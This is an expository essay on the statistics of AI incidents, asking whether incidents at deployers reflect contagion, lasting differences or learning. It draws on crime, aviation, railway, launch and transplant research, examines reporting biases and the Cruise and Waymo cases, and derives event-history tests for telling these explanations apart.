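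In *Identifying dynamic spillovers of crime with a causal approach to model selection*, Caetano and Maheshri (2018) used a statistical test to choose a model in which hidden causes no longer appeared to distort the results. In eight years of reported crime in Dallas, they found some spillover within certain types of crime, but no evidence that lighter crimes caused more severe ones. If AI followed the same pattern, a run of minor incidents would not by itself make a serious one more likely.

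Crime prevention projects provide weaker evidence than they first seem to that one incident raises the chance of the next. A review of 19 studies, summarized in the College of Policing's *Measures to reduce repeat victimisation* (2023), found that protecting recently burgled homes and their neighbours reduced burglary. But a better lock helps whether the first burglary made another more likely or the house was already an easy target, and none of the studies chose the protected areas at random.

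Overall, the burglary research supports a real but short-lived increase in risk after a burglary, on top of large, lasting differences between places. The size of the increase is uncertain, and most of the known errors make it look bigger than it is.

### How an AI incident could cause another at the same deployer

The burglary findings are better evidence about deliberate misuse of AI than about accidents, because a burglar can learn from one burglary and return. Many AI incidents, such as a chatbot inventing legal cases, have no offender trying to cause them.

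A deployer that leaves a fault in service will probably have repeat incidents, but this is usually not contagion. If a fault makes a chatbot give two patients the same wrong dose, preventing the first incident would not have prevented the second. The deployer's risk had been high since the fault appeared, so this is a case of heterogeneity that changes over time.

An unrepaired fault leads to contagion only if the first incident adds to the danger. Bernasco mentions a burglar who breaks a lock, making it easy for others to get in until someone replaces it. Similarly, an AI assistant that resets a password for the wrong person may give that person an account they can use to deceive others.

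A hurried fix is a clearer case, because the deployer would not have made it without the first incident. Suppose a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice about a painkiller, and overnight its deployer blocks every question that mentions the drug. A user who has taken an overdose then gets no advice to call an ambulance. The two incidents have different causes, so the AI Incident Database would not class the second as a variant of the first. Researchers would need dated records of each deployer's changes and incidents to find out how often this happens. Burglary has no close parallel, so the main argument for this mechanism is that it is plausible.

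Publicity may have a larger effect. News that someone has manipulated an AI system tells other people that it is possible, and some will try it themselves. Morgan describes similar information sharing among convicted burglars interviewed in Cambridge, England, almost half of whom had committed a burglary after a first-hand tip from another burglar. *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime* (2019) applies the idea of a boost to cybercrime, with examples that include an offender who learns how to overcome a security system. A method of manipulating an AI system can reach far more people than a tip about one house, but it stops working once the deployer blocks it. A Hawkes process, with a sharp rise in risk that later fades, suits this pattern well. Publicity can also increase reports without increasing harm, which would look the same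 in a count of incidents.

Investigators could compare the methods used in each incident. Bernasco cites research in which repeat burglaries soon after the first resembled it more closely in means of entry than later repeats did. If the incidents that follow a widely reported manipulation use the same trick, imitators may well be responsible. But people who independently discovered the same unrepaired fault would also use that trick, so investigators would need to know whether the later users had heard about the first incident.

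### Spread between deployers

Contagion can also raise the risk at other targets. Johnson, Bernasco and colleagues (2007), in *Space–Time Patterns of Risk*, found that homes within 200 metres of a burgled home had a temporarily higher risk of burglary in all ten areas they studied, across five countries. For AI deployers, using the same model may matter more than being physically close. Someone who learns to manipulate one company's customer service assistant can try the same method on other companies' assistants that run on that model.

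A shared model can also produce clusters of incidents without one causing another. The two lawyers who filed invented cases had both relied on ChatGPT, but the first lawyer's mistake did not cause the second's. If a developer releases a faulty update, dozens of deployers may have incidents in the same week because they all received it at once. This resembles Ornstein and Hammond's simulated city, where risk rose across a whole district and the test falsely indicated contagion. To tell the two apart, an investigator could ask whether the later incidents would still have happened if the first deployer had never used the model. They would have if the cause was a faulty update, but many would not have if attackers had learned their method at the first deployer.

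Suppose each incident causes an average of 0.2 more at the same deployer and 0.3 more at others. The combined branching ratio is 0.5, so each initial incident leads to an average of 2 in total, including itself. A researcher who looked only for repeats at the same deployer would find a ratio of 0.2 and a total of 1.25, and would miss most of the contagion. The spread between deployers would also do little to explain why a few deployers have so many incidents, because it distributes incidents among many deployers.

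## Deployers learn, so an incident lowers the chance of another

An incident can also make the next one less likely. It may expose a fault that testing missed, and the deployer has a reason to fix it because of lawsuits, lost customers and regulators' questions. In the urn model, the deployer removes some red balls after drawing one.

After an incident, an AI deployer can correct every copy of a system at once, whereas an airline must retrain its pilots one by one. Allmendinger and colleagues mention that the robotaxi company Cruise recalled the software of all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023, and that Snap added safeguards to its My AI chatbot. They also mention that Meta switched off face recognition on Facebook in late 2021, after a $650 million settlement over privacy. But withdrawing a system ends its incidents by ending its use, so it doesn't show that the deployer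 can now run such a system more safely.

### Airlines, railways and rockets

Most of the statistical evidence that organisations learn from failure comes from industries with long accident records. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) studied accidents and less serious safety incidents at US commercial airlines from 1983 to 1997. Using data from 1,781 airline-years, it predicted each airline's events per 100,000 departures from its events in the previous three years, giving recent years more weight.

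Airlines with more past events had slightly lower event rates afterwards. Each additional past event was associated with 0.041 fewer events per 100,000 departures, or about 1% of the average rate of 4.07. The variety of causes had a much larger association, with 1.66 fewer events per 100,000 departures, or about 41% of the average rate, for each standard deviation increase in variety.

An airline executive gave Haunschild and Sullivan an example of how varied causes might help an airline learn. One of the airline's pilots took off without de-icing the plane. Within a year, a maintenance crew forgot to replace the engines' drive covers, and both engines lost oil in flight. Because the causes were so different, the airline looked for something they shared instead of blaming the pilot for the first accident and the crew for the second. It found a culture that put on-time departure first.

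The strength of this evidence for learning depends on how the model treats lasting differences between airlines. Haunschild and Sullivan mainly used random effects, which give each airline its own baseline rate but assume that the baseline is unrelated to the other predictors. Past events violate that assumption because an airline with a high baseline will have had more of them. This violation would tend to hide learning. They therefore also used fixed effects, which compare each airline only with its own average, and their main results on varied causes held.

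But fixed effects can create false signs of learning. One unlucky year raises an airline's average, so its other years look better by comparison even if nothing has changed. This bias is larger with fewer years of data. The variety of causes is also hard to separate from the number of events, since the two were correlated at 0.82 across airlines.

Some of the detailed results are also odd. The number of past events had no detectable effect among airlines that flew few types of aircraft, but among those that flew many, each past event was associated with about one fewer event per 100,000 departures. That estimate is hard to take literally, because three more past events would reduce these airlines' average rate from 2.8 to about zero.

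*Aspiration performance and railroads' patterns of learning from train wrecks and crashes* (Dahlin and Baum, 2007) analysed the accident costs of the large US freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. When a railroad's accident rate was far from the level it aimed for, it benefited less from its own experience and more from that of other railroads. A later chapter by the same researchers, *My Accident or Yours?*, lists four ways a railroad can learn from accidents: analysing its own, copying what others did after theirs, adopting an outside investigator's recommendations, or following new regulations.

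Three of these four can make a company safer even if it has not had an accident itself. Comparing companies that have had an incident with companies that have not can therefore miss learning. If one law firm's invented citations lead every firm to check its citations, all of them have learned, but the comparison will show no difference.

The most optimistic findings come from space launches. strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure* summarises a 2010 study in which Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai analysed more than 4,600 orbital launches between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Organisations that had failed before were less likely to fail afterwards than those that had not. Madsen and Desai estimated that, a year later, organisations still had 89% of the knowledge they had gained from a failure, but only 34% of what they had gained from a success.

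Two space shuttle flights illustrate the difference between how an organization responds to a close call and to a disaster. In 2002, Atlantis lost a piece of insulating foam during launch but completed its mission, and NASA did little to investigate. The next year, the same kind of damage destroyed Columbia and killed its crew of seven. An investigative commission then went through 30,000 documents and recommended 29 changes. If AI deployers behave similarly, they will learn from incidents that cause serious harm but ignore close calls they could have learned from earlier.

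However, a comparison between launch organisations can also reflect lasting differences between them. An organisation with a large budget may be better able to survive a failure and also build more reliable rockets. *Analysis of the Causes and Consequences of Launch Failures* (Todd, Feast and colleagues, 2024) gives another reason for caution, reporting that more than 5% of orbital launches still fail, with no significant improvement in fifty years. Individual organisations may still have learned if new companies and rockets kept introducing new faults.

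### Finding learning in random data

*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* (Bennett and Snyder, 2017) raised a more basic objection to studies in this field, which often predict each outcome from an organisation's running totals of successes and failures. When Bennett and Snyder applied this method to random data, in which nobody learned anything, the results still showed learning.

Suppose a surgeon loses one patient in a hundred, purely by chance, and never improves. If we start a new stretch of operations after each death, every completed stretch is a run of successes that ends in a death. The death always comes after the successes have built up, so the fitted model shows successes making a death more likely. Another run of successes follows the death, so the model also shows deaths making the next one less likely.

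The false effect can be large. In one simulated record of 1,000 attempts with a 1% risk of failure, each past failure seemed to lower the risk by 3.1 percentage points, about three times the actual risk. Running totals also make the usual tests of statistical significance unreliable, because they keep drifting instead of varying around a fixed level. In Bennett and Snyder's simulations, these tests found a significant effect about half the time, instead of the expected 5%.

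Bennett and Snyder then studied liver transplants in the United States, where about 1% of patients died within a day. They first applied the standard method, which compares each hospital with itself, to 41,704 transplants. Each past death seemed to lower the risk of another by 0.17 percentage points. But when they replaced the real outcomes with random ones, the apparent effect was about twice as large, at 0.35 points.

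They instead looked only at a hospital's most recent transplants and left out the running total of successes. In simulations, this method correctly detected whether learning was present. Across about 111,600 real transplants, it detected no learning. If the previous patient had died within a day, the next patient's risk was 0.74 percentage points (roughly 70%) higher, though the estimate was very uncertain. Earlier deaths made no clear difference.

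This does not prove that one death caused another, since a temporary problem at a hospital could affect two patients in a row. It also does not rule out slow learning. Hospitals averaged one transplant about every nine days, so the ten previous transplants covered about three months. The method could have missed an improvement at a hospital that took a year to change its practice.

The paper won the 2026 best paper award from Strategy Science, the journal that published it, and the awards committee called the flaw "fundamental" (Strategy Science, 2026). Bennett and Snyder were more careful. They listed the airline, railway and launch studies as examples of similar methods but did not reanalyse them, and they noted that other features of each study might reduce the problem.

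The objection applies most directly to the launch study, which used both running totals. The railway study used total operating experience and total accident experience, which are close equivalents. The objection applies less to the airline study because it used a three-year window and did not count safe flights.

Field research gives less reason than the statistical studies to expect that organisations learn from failure. Bennett and Snyder cite Anita Tucker and Amy Edmondson, who observed hospital nurses and concluded that hospitals were not learning from their daily errors. Edmondson also asked executives how many of their organisations' failures deserved blame. They usually said 2% to 5%, but admitted that their organisations treated 70% to 90% as blameworthy. Staff who expect blame learn to report fewer failures, so an organisation's recorded failures can drop even if its actual failures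 don't.

### Why a better year does not prove learning

Regression to the mean can make deployers appear to learn even when none do. Suppose 160 deployers average one incident a year, and their rates follow the gamma curve with shape 1. All use AI equally, and none changes anything. The forecasting formula for lasting differences then predicts (1 + *k*)/2 incidents next year for a deployer that had *k* this year.

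| Incidents this year | Deployers | Expected incidents per deployer next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 40 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 5 or more (average 6) | 5 | 3.5 |

A deployer with four incidents should expect 2.5 the next year, even though its risk has not changed. If a regulator inspected the ten deployers with four or more incidents, their total would fall from 50 to about 30 even if the inspections had no effect. The 80 deployers with no incidents would have about 40 between them.

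A larger fall at a single deployer is also weak evidence of learning. In this model, a deployer with four incidents has a 35% chance of having one or none the next year without changing anything. If it had learned enough to halve its rate, the chance would be 66%, only about twice as high. But if 100 deployers each had four incidents, we would expect about 250 incidents the next year without learning and 125 if every deployer had halved its rate, a difference too large to be due to chance.

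Haunschild and Sullivan considered regression to the mean when they tested whether airlines learned to avoid particular causes of accidents. Past accidents with a given cause were associated with fewer later accidents of the same type, but only for accidents with a single cause. They argued that regression to the mean would have affected accidents with multiple causes too. This argument is not decisive, because regression to the mean is strongest where counts are lowest, and accidents with only one particular cause are rare.

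### Growing use and departing deployers

Deployers can also learn from incidents and still have more of them. Suppose a company's chatbot answers 1 million questions in its first year and has four incidents. The company fixes several faults, and the next year the chatbot answers 3 million questions and has six incidents. The number of incidents has risen by half, but the rate has fallen from four per million questions to two. Even a rising rate would not rule out learning if the new customers asked about more dangerous subjects.

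Deployers that shut down after an incident cause a different problem. Suppose the table's ten deployers with four or more incidents all stop using AI at the end of the year. The remaining 150 had 110 incidents and should have about 130 the next year, so two analysts could reach opposite conclusions.

- An analyst who compares all the deployers active in each year sees the average fall from 1 to 0.87, which looks like learning.
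- An analyst who follows only the 150 survivors sees their average rise from 0.73 to 0.87, so they seem to be getting worse.

Neither conclusion is right, because no deployer's risk has changed. The first average falls because most of the ten deployers that left were high-risk. The second rises because the deployers that stayed had avoided a very bad first year, some of them by luck. To avoid both errors, an analyst would have to keep the deployers that left in the first year's data, record when they left, and compare the later incidents of those that stayed with the forecast of 130.

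An analyst would make a worse mistake by recording the ten deployers that shut down as having no incidents in the second year, because they could not have had any. Incidents fall because risky deployers have gone, and a regulator who mistook this for learning might trust the remaining deployers too much.

### How AI deployers respond to incidents

Researchers often divide learning from incidents into four stages: investigating the incident, planning changes, making them, and checking whether they worked. Most of what researchers know about AI deployers comes from public statements, which seldom cover the last two stages.

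Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, used language models to classify the responses described in news articles, one for each of 6,893 incident entries. They started from an existing list of ways to reduce AI risk and added four categories:

- corrective and restrictive actions
- legal, regulatory and enforcement actions
- financial, economic and market controls
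- avoidance and denial

In each database that Popchanovska and colleagues used, at least three-quarters of the entries included a response from the added categories. But many of these responses come from courts, regulators or other outsiders, so they may show nothing about what the deployer did. The researchers also state that a recorded response may be only a promise or advice to users, and that they did not check whether anyone carried it out or whether it prevented a repeat.

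Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database. Only 48, or 5%, had a report that the editors tagged as a response. Since the editors began to seek out responses in 2023, the share among new incidents has been 5.8%. For a report to count as a response, the developer or deployer must publicly acknowledge the incident, but need not explain the cause or change anything.

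This low figure therefore does not show that 95% of deployers failed to learn. A company may fix a fault without telling anyone, perhaps because its lawyers advise against admitting it, or it may apologise publicly without changing the system. Richards and colleagues also found tentative signs that organisations harmed by AI got more substantial responses than individual users, so public responses may partly reflect who complained.

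Securities filings are a more formal source, because companies can be liable for misleading statements in them. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether companies changed the risks they described in these filings after an incident. Of the 1,901 incidents in their sample, 23 (about 1%) led to a revision that referred to the incident's technology, product or harm. For example, Tesla named its Full Self-Driving feature in a July 2022 filing after a fatal crash. The companies themselves reported 33 of the incidents (1.7%).

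These filings are a poor measure of learning. Companies write them to tell investors about financial risks, so a large company can fix a dangerous fault without mentioning it if the cost is small. It can also describe the risk more fully to protect itself from lawsuits without changing the product. The 1% figure shows that incidents rarely change what companies tell investors, but it doesn't measure how often companies change their systems.

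A study of ordinary software failures comes closer to measuring learning. Pope and Sillito (2026) examined 477 incident reports from Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, which publishes its reports, task lists and code changes. They traced what engineers did about the 1,362 improvements proposed in the reports. About 30% of the proposals had no link to a task or code change, which made them harder to follow. Engineers completed most of the proposals that the researchers could trace, but typically took more than twice as long as they did for other changes, even though they treated the work as high priority.

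This evidence covers the third stage because it shows whether the organisation made the changes it planned. It does not settle the fourth, since a completed change may not prevent the next failure. Outsiders usually cannot observe even the third stage at AI deployers, because few publish their code or internal task lists.

### Cruise after October 2023

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of one of Cruise's driverless cars. The car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company halted its driverless service nationwide. Cruise also issued a recall that changed how its software responded after a collision. In December 2024, Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business.

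The recall addressed a specific fault across the whole fleet, which is good evidence that Cruise responded to the incident. But we can't tell whether Cruise's cars became safer on public roads, because the company never restarted its driverless service. Cruise did return some cars to the road in 2024, but with safety drivers, who could prevent many of the incidents that a driverless car would have.

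Cruise's record shows no driverless incidents after its serious accident because its driverless service ended. In a database that recorded only incidents, this would look like perfect learning. Cruise may have learned a great deal, but it left the market before anyone could test this.

### Waymo's freeway pauses and recalls in 2026

Waymo had repeated problems in 2026 but kept operating. In November, California barred its driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, November 2026). Waymo says that nobody was hurt and nothing collided. It then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet (Carscoops,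 *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, November 2026).

Waymo may have learned from the first pause even though a second followed. It may have corrected the first fault and then met a different one, but if the same fault caused both pauses, it would be reasonable to suspect that Waymo had learned nothing. If its cars drove ten times as many freeway miles between the two pauses as before the first, a second problem could also be compatible with a much lower rate of problems per freeway mile.

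The pauses don't show learning either, because, like Cruise's shutdown, they prevent freeway incidents by keeping the cars off freeways. A nationwide pause suggests that the company took the problem seriously, since California's order applied only in that state. But testing for learning will require counting both new incidents and freeway miles after the cars return. Waymo's low crash rate compared with human drivers doesn't show learning, because a system can be safe from the start without improving after its mistakes.

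The recalls are a better test of learning, because Waymo's cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Each recall identifies a fault and each repair has a date, so investigators could compare how often the fault caused trouble per mile before and after the repair, and check whether unrelated problems fell by the same amount. If only the repaired fault became rarer, the repair would be a likely reason. One recall still had no fix, so this comparison could not yet be made for it.

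## Exposure and reporting can produce the pattern

Even with a full count of its freeway miles, Waymo's safety would be hard to judge from a list of incidents that left some out. Public databases contain only the incidents that somebody noticed, linked to AI and reported. The number recorded for a deployer therefore depends on three things:

recorded incidents = incident rate × exposure × reporting chance

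The reporting chance is the share of incidents that reach the database. Suppose two deployers run equally safe chatbots, but one has more customers and attracts more press coverage.

| | Deployer A | Deployer B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents per million conversations | 5 | 5 |
| Conversations in the year | 8 million | 2 million |
| Actual incidents | 40 | 10 |
| Reporting chance | 50% | 20% |
| Recorded incidents | 20 | 2 |

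A has ten times as many recorded incidents as B. Dividing by the number of conversations only partly corrects this, since A still appears to have 2.5 incidents per million conversations and B appears to have 1. B could be five times as risky as A per conversation and still have half as many recorded incidents.

The five companies with the most incidents in the SEC sample average about ninety times as many as the others. If they had ten times the exposure and each of their incidents were nine times as likely to be reported, that would explain the gap without any difference in safety. Nobody has measured either factor for these companies, so this is only a possible explanation.

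### How an incident reaches a database

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe six filters between an incident and a database entry. The harm must be detectable, and someone must recognise that AI was involved. Someone must then make a record, and the record must reach a person who reports it. The database must pick up the report, and the event must fit its definition of an incident. The losses multiply across the filters, so if 90% of a deployer's incidents pass each one, 53% reach the database, but if 70% pass each one, only 12% do.

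A shocking chatbot reply to an English-speaking customer is probably more likely to be reported than a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which analysed 1,331 incidents involving children, adds that slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produce a single event to report. A deployer that causes this kind of harm may therefore have fewer recorded incidents than one with a single embarrassing failure.

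Mengesha and colleagues also show how far the number of entries can diverge from the rate of harm. They estimated how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm when people in the United States raised the subject.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
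| Estimated conversations on the subject | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |

The share of these conversations that went badly fell from about 60% to 33%, while the number of entries rose sixfold. The estimates are rough, because they apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot. Allowing for this uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues gave a 59% probability that use had grown while harm per conversation fell, and a 10% probability that harm per conversation had risen.

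### Fame that looks like risk

Large, famous companies usually stay that way, so if their size and press coverage lead to more recorded incidents this year, they will probably have more next year too. This looks like heterogeneity in incident rates, and it would pass Newbold's test of comparing two separate periods. The forecasting formula would also work well, because it predicts how many incidents will be recorded, regardless of why. A regulator could therefore accurately forecast which companies will have the most recorded incidents next year without knowing which of them are careless.

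### Publicity that looks like contagion

A first incident can attract journalists, lawyers and investigators, who find others that would have gone unreported. Suppose a deployer has two incidents every month and one in ten is reported, so an average of 0.2 incidents are recorded each month. If the chance of reporting rises to one in four for a month after each recorded incident, the average for that month rises to 0.5. The extra 0.3 would look like contagion even though no incident caused another.

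NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, documented a large case of this in its 2011 report on complaints that Toyota cars accelerated unexpectedly. It identified 3,054 such complaints from owners between January 2000 and early March 2010. Complaints jumped in March 2004, when NHTSA opened a widely publicised investigation, and 71% of the total arrived after Toyota announced a recall in October 2009. Complaints about other manufacturers' cars also rose.

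The dates of the events suggest that much of the later surge came from old incidents. Over the decade, owners filed 64% of all complaints within a month of the event. In early 2010, only 42% of complaints about unexpected acceleration came that soon after the event, and about a quarter concerned events more than a year old.

Analysts can remove some reporting contagion by using event dates instead of report dates. A recall in 2009 cannot have caused an event in 2007. But publicity also makes people more likely to report new events, so a cluster can remain even when every date is correct.

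There is weaker evidence of the same effect in AI. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared monthly Google searches for "deepfake" with recorded deepfake incidents. An increase of one standard deviation in searches went with 88% more incidents, after allowing for the growing availability of deepfake software. The link was not statistically significant, and incidents could also have increased searches, since a striking deepfake makes people search for the word.

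### Fading interest and late reports that look like learning

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, warns that incidents may attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. If a deployer has 100 incidents every year, and this decline in coverage means journalists report 20 in the first year but only 10 in the second, its recorded incidents halve even though the actual number has not changed.

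The same paper points out that companies that invest more in detection find more violations. A deployer that responds to an incident by monitoring its system more closely could therefore have more recorded incidents afterwards, even as its system became safer.

Late reports also make incidents appear to decline, because counts for the most recent months are always incomplete. Abraham and colleagues found that half of the deepfake incidents since 2021 entered the database within a day or so. Even so, their correction for missing reports multiplied the latest month's count by up to five.

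Delays in other AI records are much longer. Allmendinger and colleagues could find the date when the harm began for only 1,036 of their 1,901 incidents. Where they knew both dates, the date in the database was typically 117 days after the harm began, and more than 485 days after for a quarter of the incidents. Delays this long can reverse the recorded order of two incidents and would hide any effect as brief as the rise in risk after a burglary.

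### Comparing media reports with mandatory reports

In the same study, Abraham and colleagues checked the AI Incident Database against a record that does not depend on the press. California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report collisions within ten days and mileage every year, with penalties for those that don't.

The researchers studied 75 self-driving incidents from the AI Incident Database, covered by 565 reports, from July 2014 to February 2025. No incidents occurred in 57% of the months. Reports came an average of 170 days after the incident, but the curve the researchers fitted to the delays implies a median of about 17 days. A minority of very late reports therefore accounts for most of the average.

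They compared the two records month by month from January 2019. The database never had more than 4 incidents in a month, while California had up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly counts was only 0.123. They also shifted the database by up to six months in either direction to check whether a delay explained the weak correlation. The highest correlation was 0.199, with the database two months behind, and no shift made the correlation statistically significant.

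They then sorted each month in each record into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", based on how high the count was for that record and whether it was rising. The two records were in the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa divides the improvement over chance by the largest possible improvement, so 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Here kappa is (0.153 − 0.097)/(1 − 0.097), or 0.062.

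The researchers also used an algorithm to find dates when the typical count shifted. It found three in the database and five in California's mandatory record, but only two of the dates coincided. California's record clearly reflected Cruise's suspension in October 2023, when the company's collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the database, self-driving incidents rose slightly over the next six months, though the rise was not statistically significant. The researchers attribute it to press coverage.

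Finally, they calculated a rate for the four years with mileage data. The database had 39 incidents over 23.4 million miles driven in California, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly count barely changed, but the rate fell by 0.023 per million miles each month, or about 1.1 over the whole period. That is a large drop, but it could be due to chance. If the true rate were constant, a trend at least this steep would appear about 27% of the time (p = 0.274).

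### How much the comparison proves

Some of the disagreement arises because the two records cover different events, not because of selective reporting. The database includes incidents outside California, incidents involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems, and a case about the Waze navigation app during a wildfire. The same mismatch affects the rate per mile, which divides incidents from many places by miles driven in one state.

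Small numbers also weaken the correlation. If California averaged 10 collisions a month with a standard deviation of 5, and the database picked up a random 8% of them, the expected correlation would be only about 0.4. The observed correlation of 0.123 is lower still, but even without selective press coverage it would not have been close to 1.

The phases could not have matched well either, because the database had no incidents in 54% of the months compared, and the researchers gave those months a phase that never occurs in California's record. They count 85 months (though the dates they give span only 74), which leaves 39 with at least one incident. The phases matched in 13 of those 39, and about 8 would match by chance. This is still poor agreement, but less extreme than the kappa suggests.

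The study also compares months rather than companies, so it doesn't test whether the database ranks deployers in the wrong order. It does give good reason to distrust signs of contagion or learning in the rise and fall of media-based counts.

Abraham and colleagues argue that experts can learn more from the database than statistical analysis shows. They read the reports, leaving out Tesla, and identified Cruise's arrival in California in 2022 and its departure in 2023 as important changes. But these were changes in exposure, and they already knew the industry's history, so this was not a blind test.

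### Whether severe incidents are better recorded

One way to address this is to count only severe incidents, since a death is harder to overlook than a wrong answer. This works best when the AI's role is obvious, as when a driverless car hits someone, and less well when investigators have to find out that AI was involved.

Publicity can add both missing and doubtful cases to a record, as the complaints about unexpected acceleration in Toyotas show. NHTSA received 11 complaints about fatal events in the almost ten years before the October 2009 recall and another 39 in the following five months, so the monthly rate rose about eightyfold. Half of the new complaints concerned events more than two years old. People presumably knew about these deaths at the time, but nobody had reported them to NHTSA as possible cases of unexpected acceleration. Many may not have involved unexpected acceleration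 at all, since NHTSA had confirmed a cause in the vehicle for only one of the 50.

Databases must also label severity correctly. Abraham and colleagues used a field in the AI Incident Database that rates an incident's overall impact. None of the 75 self-driving incidents was rated "severe", although some were known to have caused deaths. The field may measure social impact more than physical injury. An analyst who used it to select severe incidents would have excluded the fatal crashes.

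Even a complete list of deaths would not correct for exposure. It would also be too short to compare most deployers.

### What mandatory reporting fixes

Mandatory reporting makes the record less dependent on journalists, and California also requires companies to report the mileage needed to calculate a rate. At the US national level, NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires named companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance, but not how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel.

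The duty to report also begins only when a company learns of a crash. NHTSA acknowledges that a manufacturer whose cars automatically send it detailed crash data may report more crashes than one that relies on customers to tell it. Consumer Reports (2026) describes two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise driver-assistance system. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other when federal investigators contacted it after a month. Ford was already collecting data to evaluate the system, but had not designed that programme to transmit crash data. A company can therefore report fewer crashes by not looking for them, and Consumer Reports wants companies that can detect crashes to be required to do so.

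Changes to reporting rules can also look like learning. In June 2025, NHTSA added a minimum level of property damage for reporting less severe crashes involving automated driving. If a company had ten reportable crashes a month and four fell below the new minimum, its count would drop by 40% without any change in its driving.

Most AI deployers face no comparable requirement. Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, the only AI-specific reporting mandates were in the EU's AI Act, a California law, and a New York law that takes effect in 2027. The two state laws apply only to a few developers of the most advanced models, and only for extreme events such as catastrophic harm or loss of control. The EU's rules cover some deployers but do not require authorities to publish the reports.

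## Why totals cannot decide and when dates can

Even if the law made every deployer report every incident, so that press coverage no longer mattered, a regulator who received only each deployer's total could not tell lasting differences between deployers from contagion. Both models give the same negative binomial distribution, so totals from more deployers would not help.

A third process gives the same totals. In the "spells" model that Rockhold and Kilpatrick describe, everyone has the same risk and no event causes another, but events arrive in bouts. Most bouts contain one event and a few contain several. The shell workers' record fits this model if each woman averaged 0.38 bouts in the five weeks, with 1.23 accidents per bout. For an AI deployer, a bout could be a faulty update that causes three incidents in the week before somebody removes it.

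If the women had worked another five weeks under the same conditions, the models would have predicted different outcomes, as follows.

| Model | Average accidents, first five weeks | Average accidents, second five weeks | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting differences | 0.465 | 0.465 | 0.33 |
| Contagion | 0.465 | 0.691 | 0.37 |
| Bouts | 0.465 | 0.465 | 0 |

The correlation between periods separates bouts from the other two models, but it hardly separates lasting differences from contagion. The correlations Newbold found are therefore evidence against bouts, but little evidence for or against contagion. Comparing the average for each period is more useful. Contagion makes accidents accumulate, so the second average is e^b times the first, while under lasting differences the two averages are equal. When Rockhold and Kilpatrick tried this comparison on simulated groups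 of 1,000 patients with lasting differences and no contagion, it wrongly indicated contagion in 3% to 9% of runs, depending on the settings. The intended rate was 5%.

### Bates and Neyman's argument for event histories

The mathematics behind such comparisons comes from Bates and Neyman's *Contributions to the Theory of Accident Proneness* (1952). They proved that, for a given number of accidents, the way a person's accidents divide between categories does not depend on how prone the person is. Their categories were kinds of accident, such as light and severe, but the result also holds when the categories are two years. Their sequel, *Contributions to the Theory of Accident Proneness. 2. True or False Contagion* (1952), covers how to distinguish lasting differences between people from a model in which risk depends on past accidents and on experience. Heckman credits them with showing that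 this requires each person's event history, after earlier researchers had tried and failed to do it from totals.

For deployers the result takes three lines to derive. Suppose a deployer has a constant rate of λ incidents a year.

1. Its chance of *i* incidents in year one and *j* in year two is [e^(−λ) λ^i / i!] × [e^(−λ) λ^j / j!].
2. Its chance of *n* = *i* + *j* incidents over the two years together is e^(−2λ) (2λ)^n / n!.
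3. Dividing the first by the second gives the chance of that split, given the total: n!/(i! j!) × (1/2)^n.

The rate λ cancels, so each incident is equally likely to fall in either year, whether the deployer is careful or careless. If a deployer had two incidents, the chance is 1/4 that both fell in year one, 1/2 that one fell in each year, and 1/4 that both fell in year two. These chances are the same for every rate, so they also hold for any mixture of rates, and the analyst does not need to assume the gamma curve.

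### The two-year test

The chances are different under contagion, where incidents cause further incidents. Suppose a deployer's incident rate is a + bk after *k* incidents, and it has exactly two incidents in two years, at times t₁ and t₂.

1. The probability of this history is the product of three parts. The deployer has no incident until t₁ and then has one, which contributes a e^(−a t₁). It has none until t₂ and then another, which contributes (a + b) e^(−(a+b)(t₂−t₁)). It then has none until the end of year two, which contributes e^(−(a+2b)(2−t₂)).
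2. Multiplying these and collecting terms gives a constant times e^(b t₁) × e^(b t₂). Each incident's date therefore has a weight of e^(bt), whatever the date of the other.
3. If *b* is ln 2, or about 0.69 incidents a year, the weight doubles every year. Each incident then falls in year one with a chance of 1/3 and in year two with a chance of 2/3.

| When the two incidents happen | Lasting differences | Contagion, b = ln 2 |
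|---|---|---|
| Both in year one | 1/4 | 1/9 |
| One in each year | 1/2 | 4/9 |
| Both in year two | 1/4 | 4/9 |

Late dates are more common under contagion because an early incident leaves more time for others to follow, so deployers with early incidents often have more than two by the end. Learning makes early dates more common.

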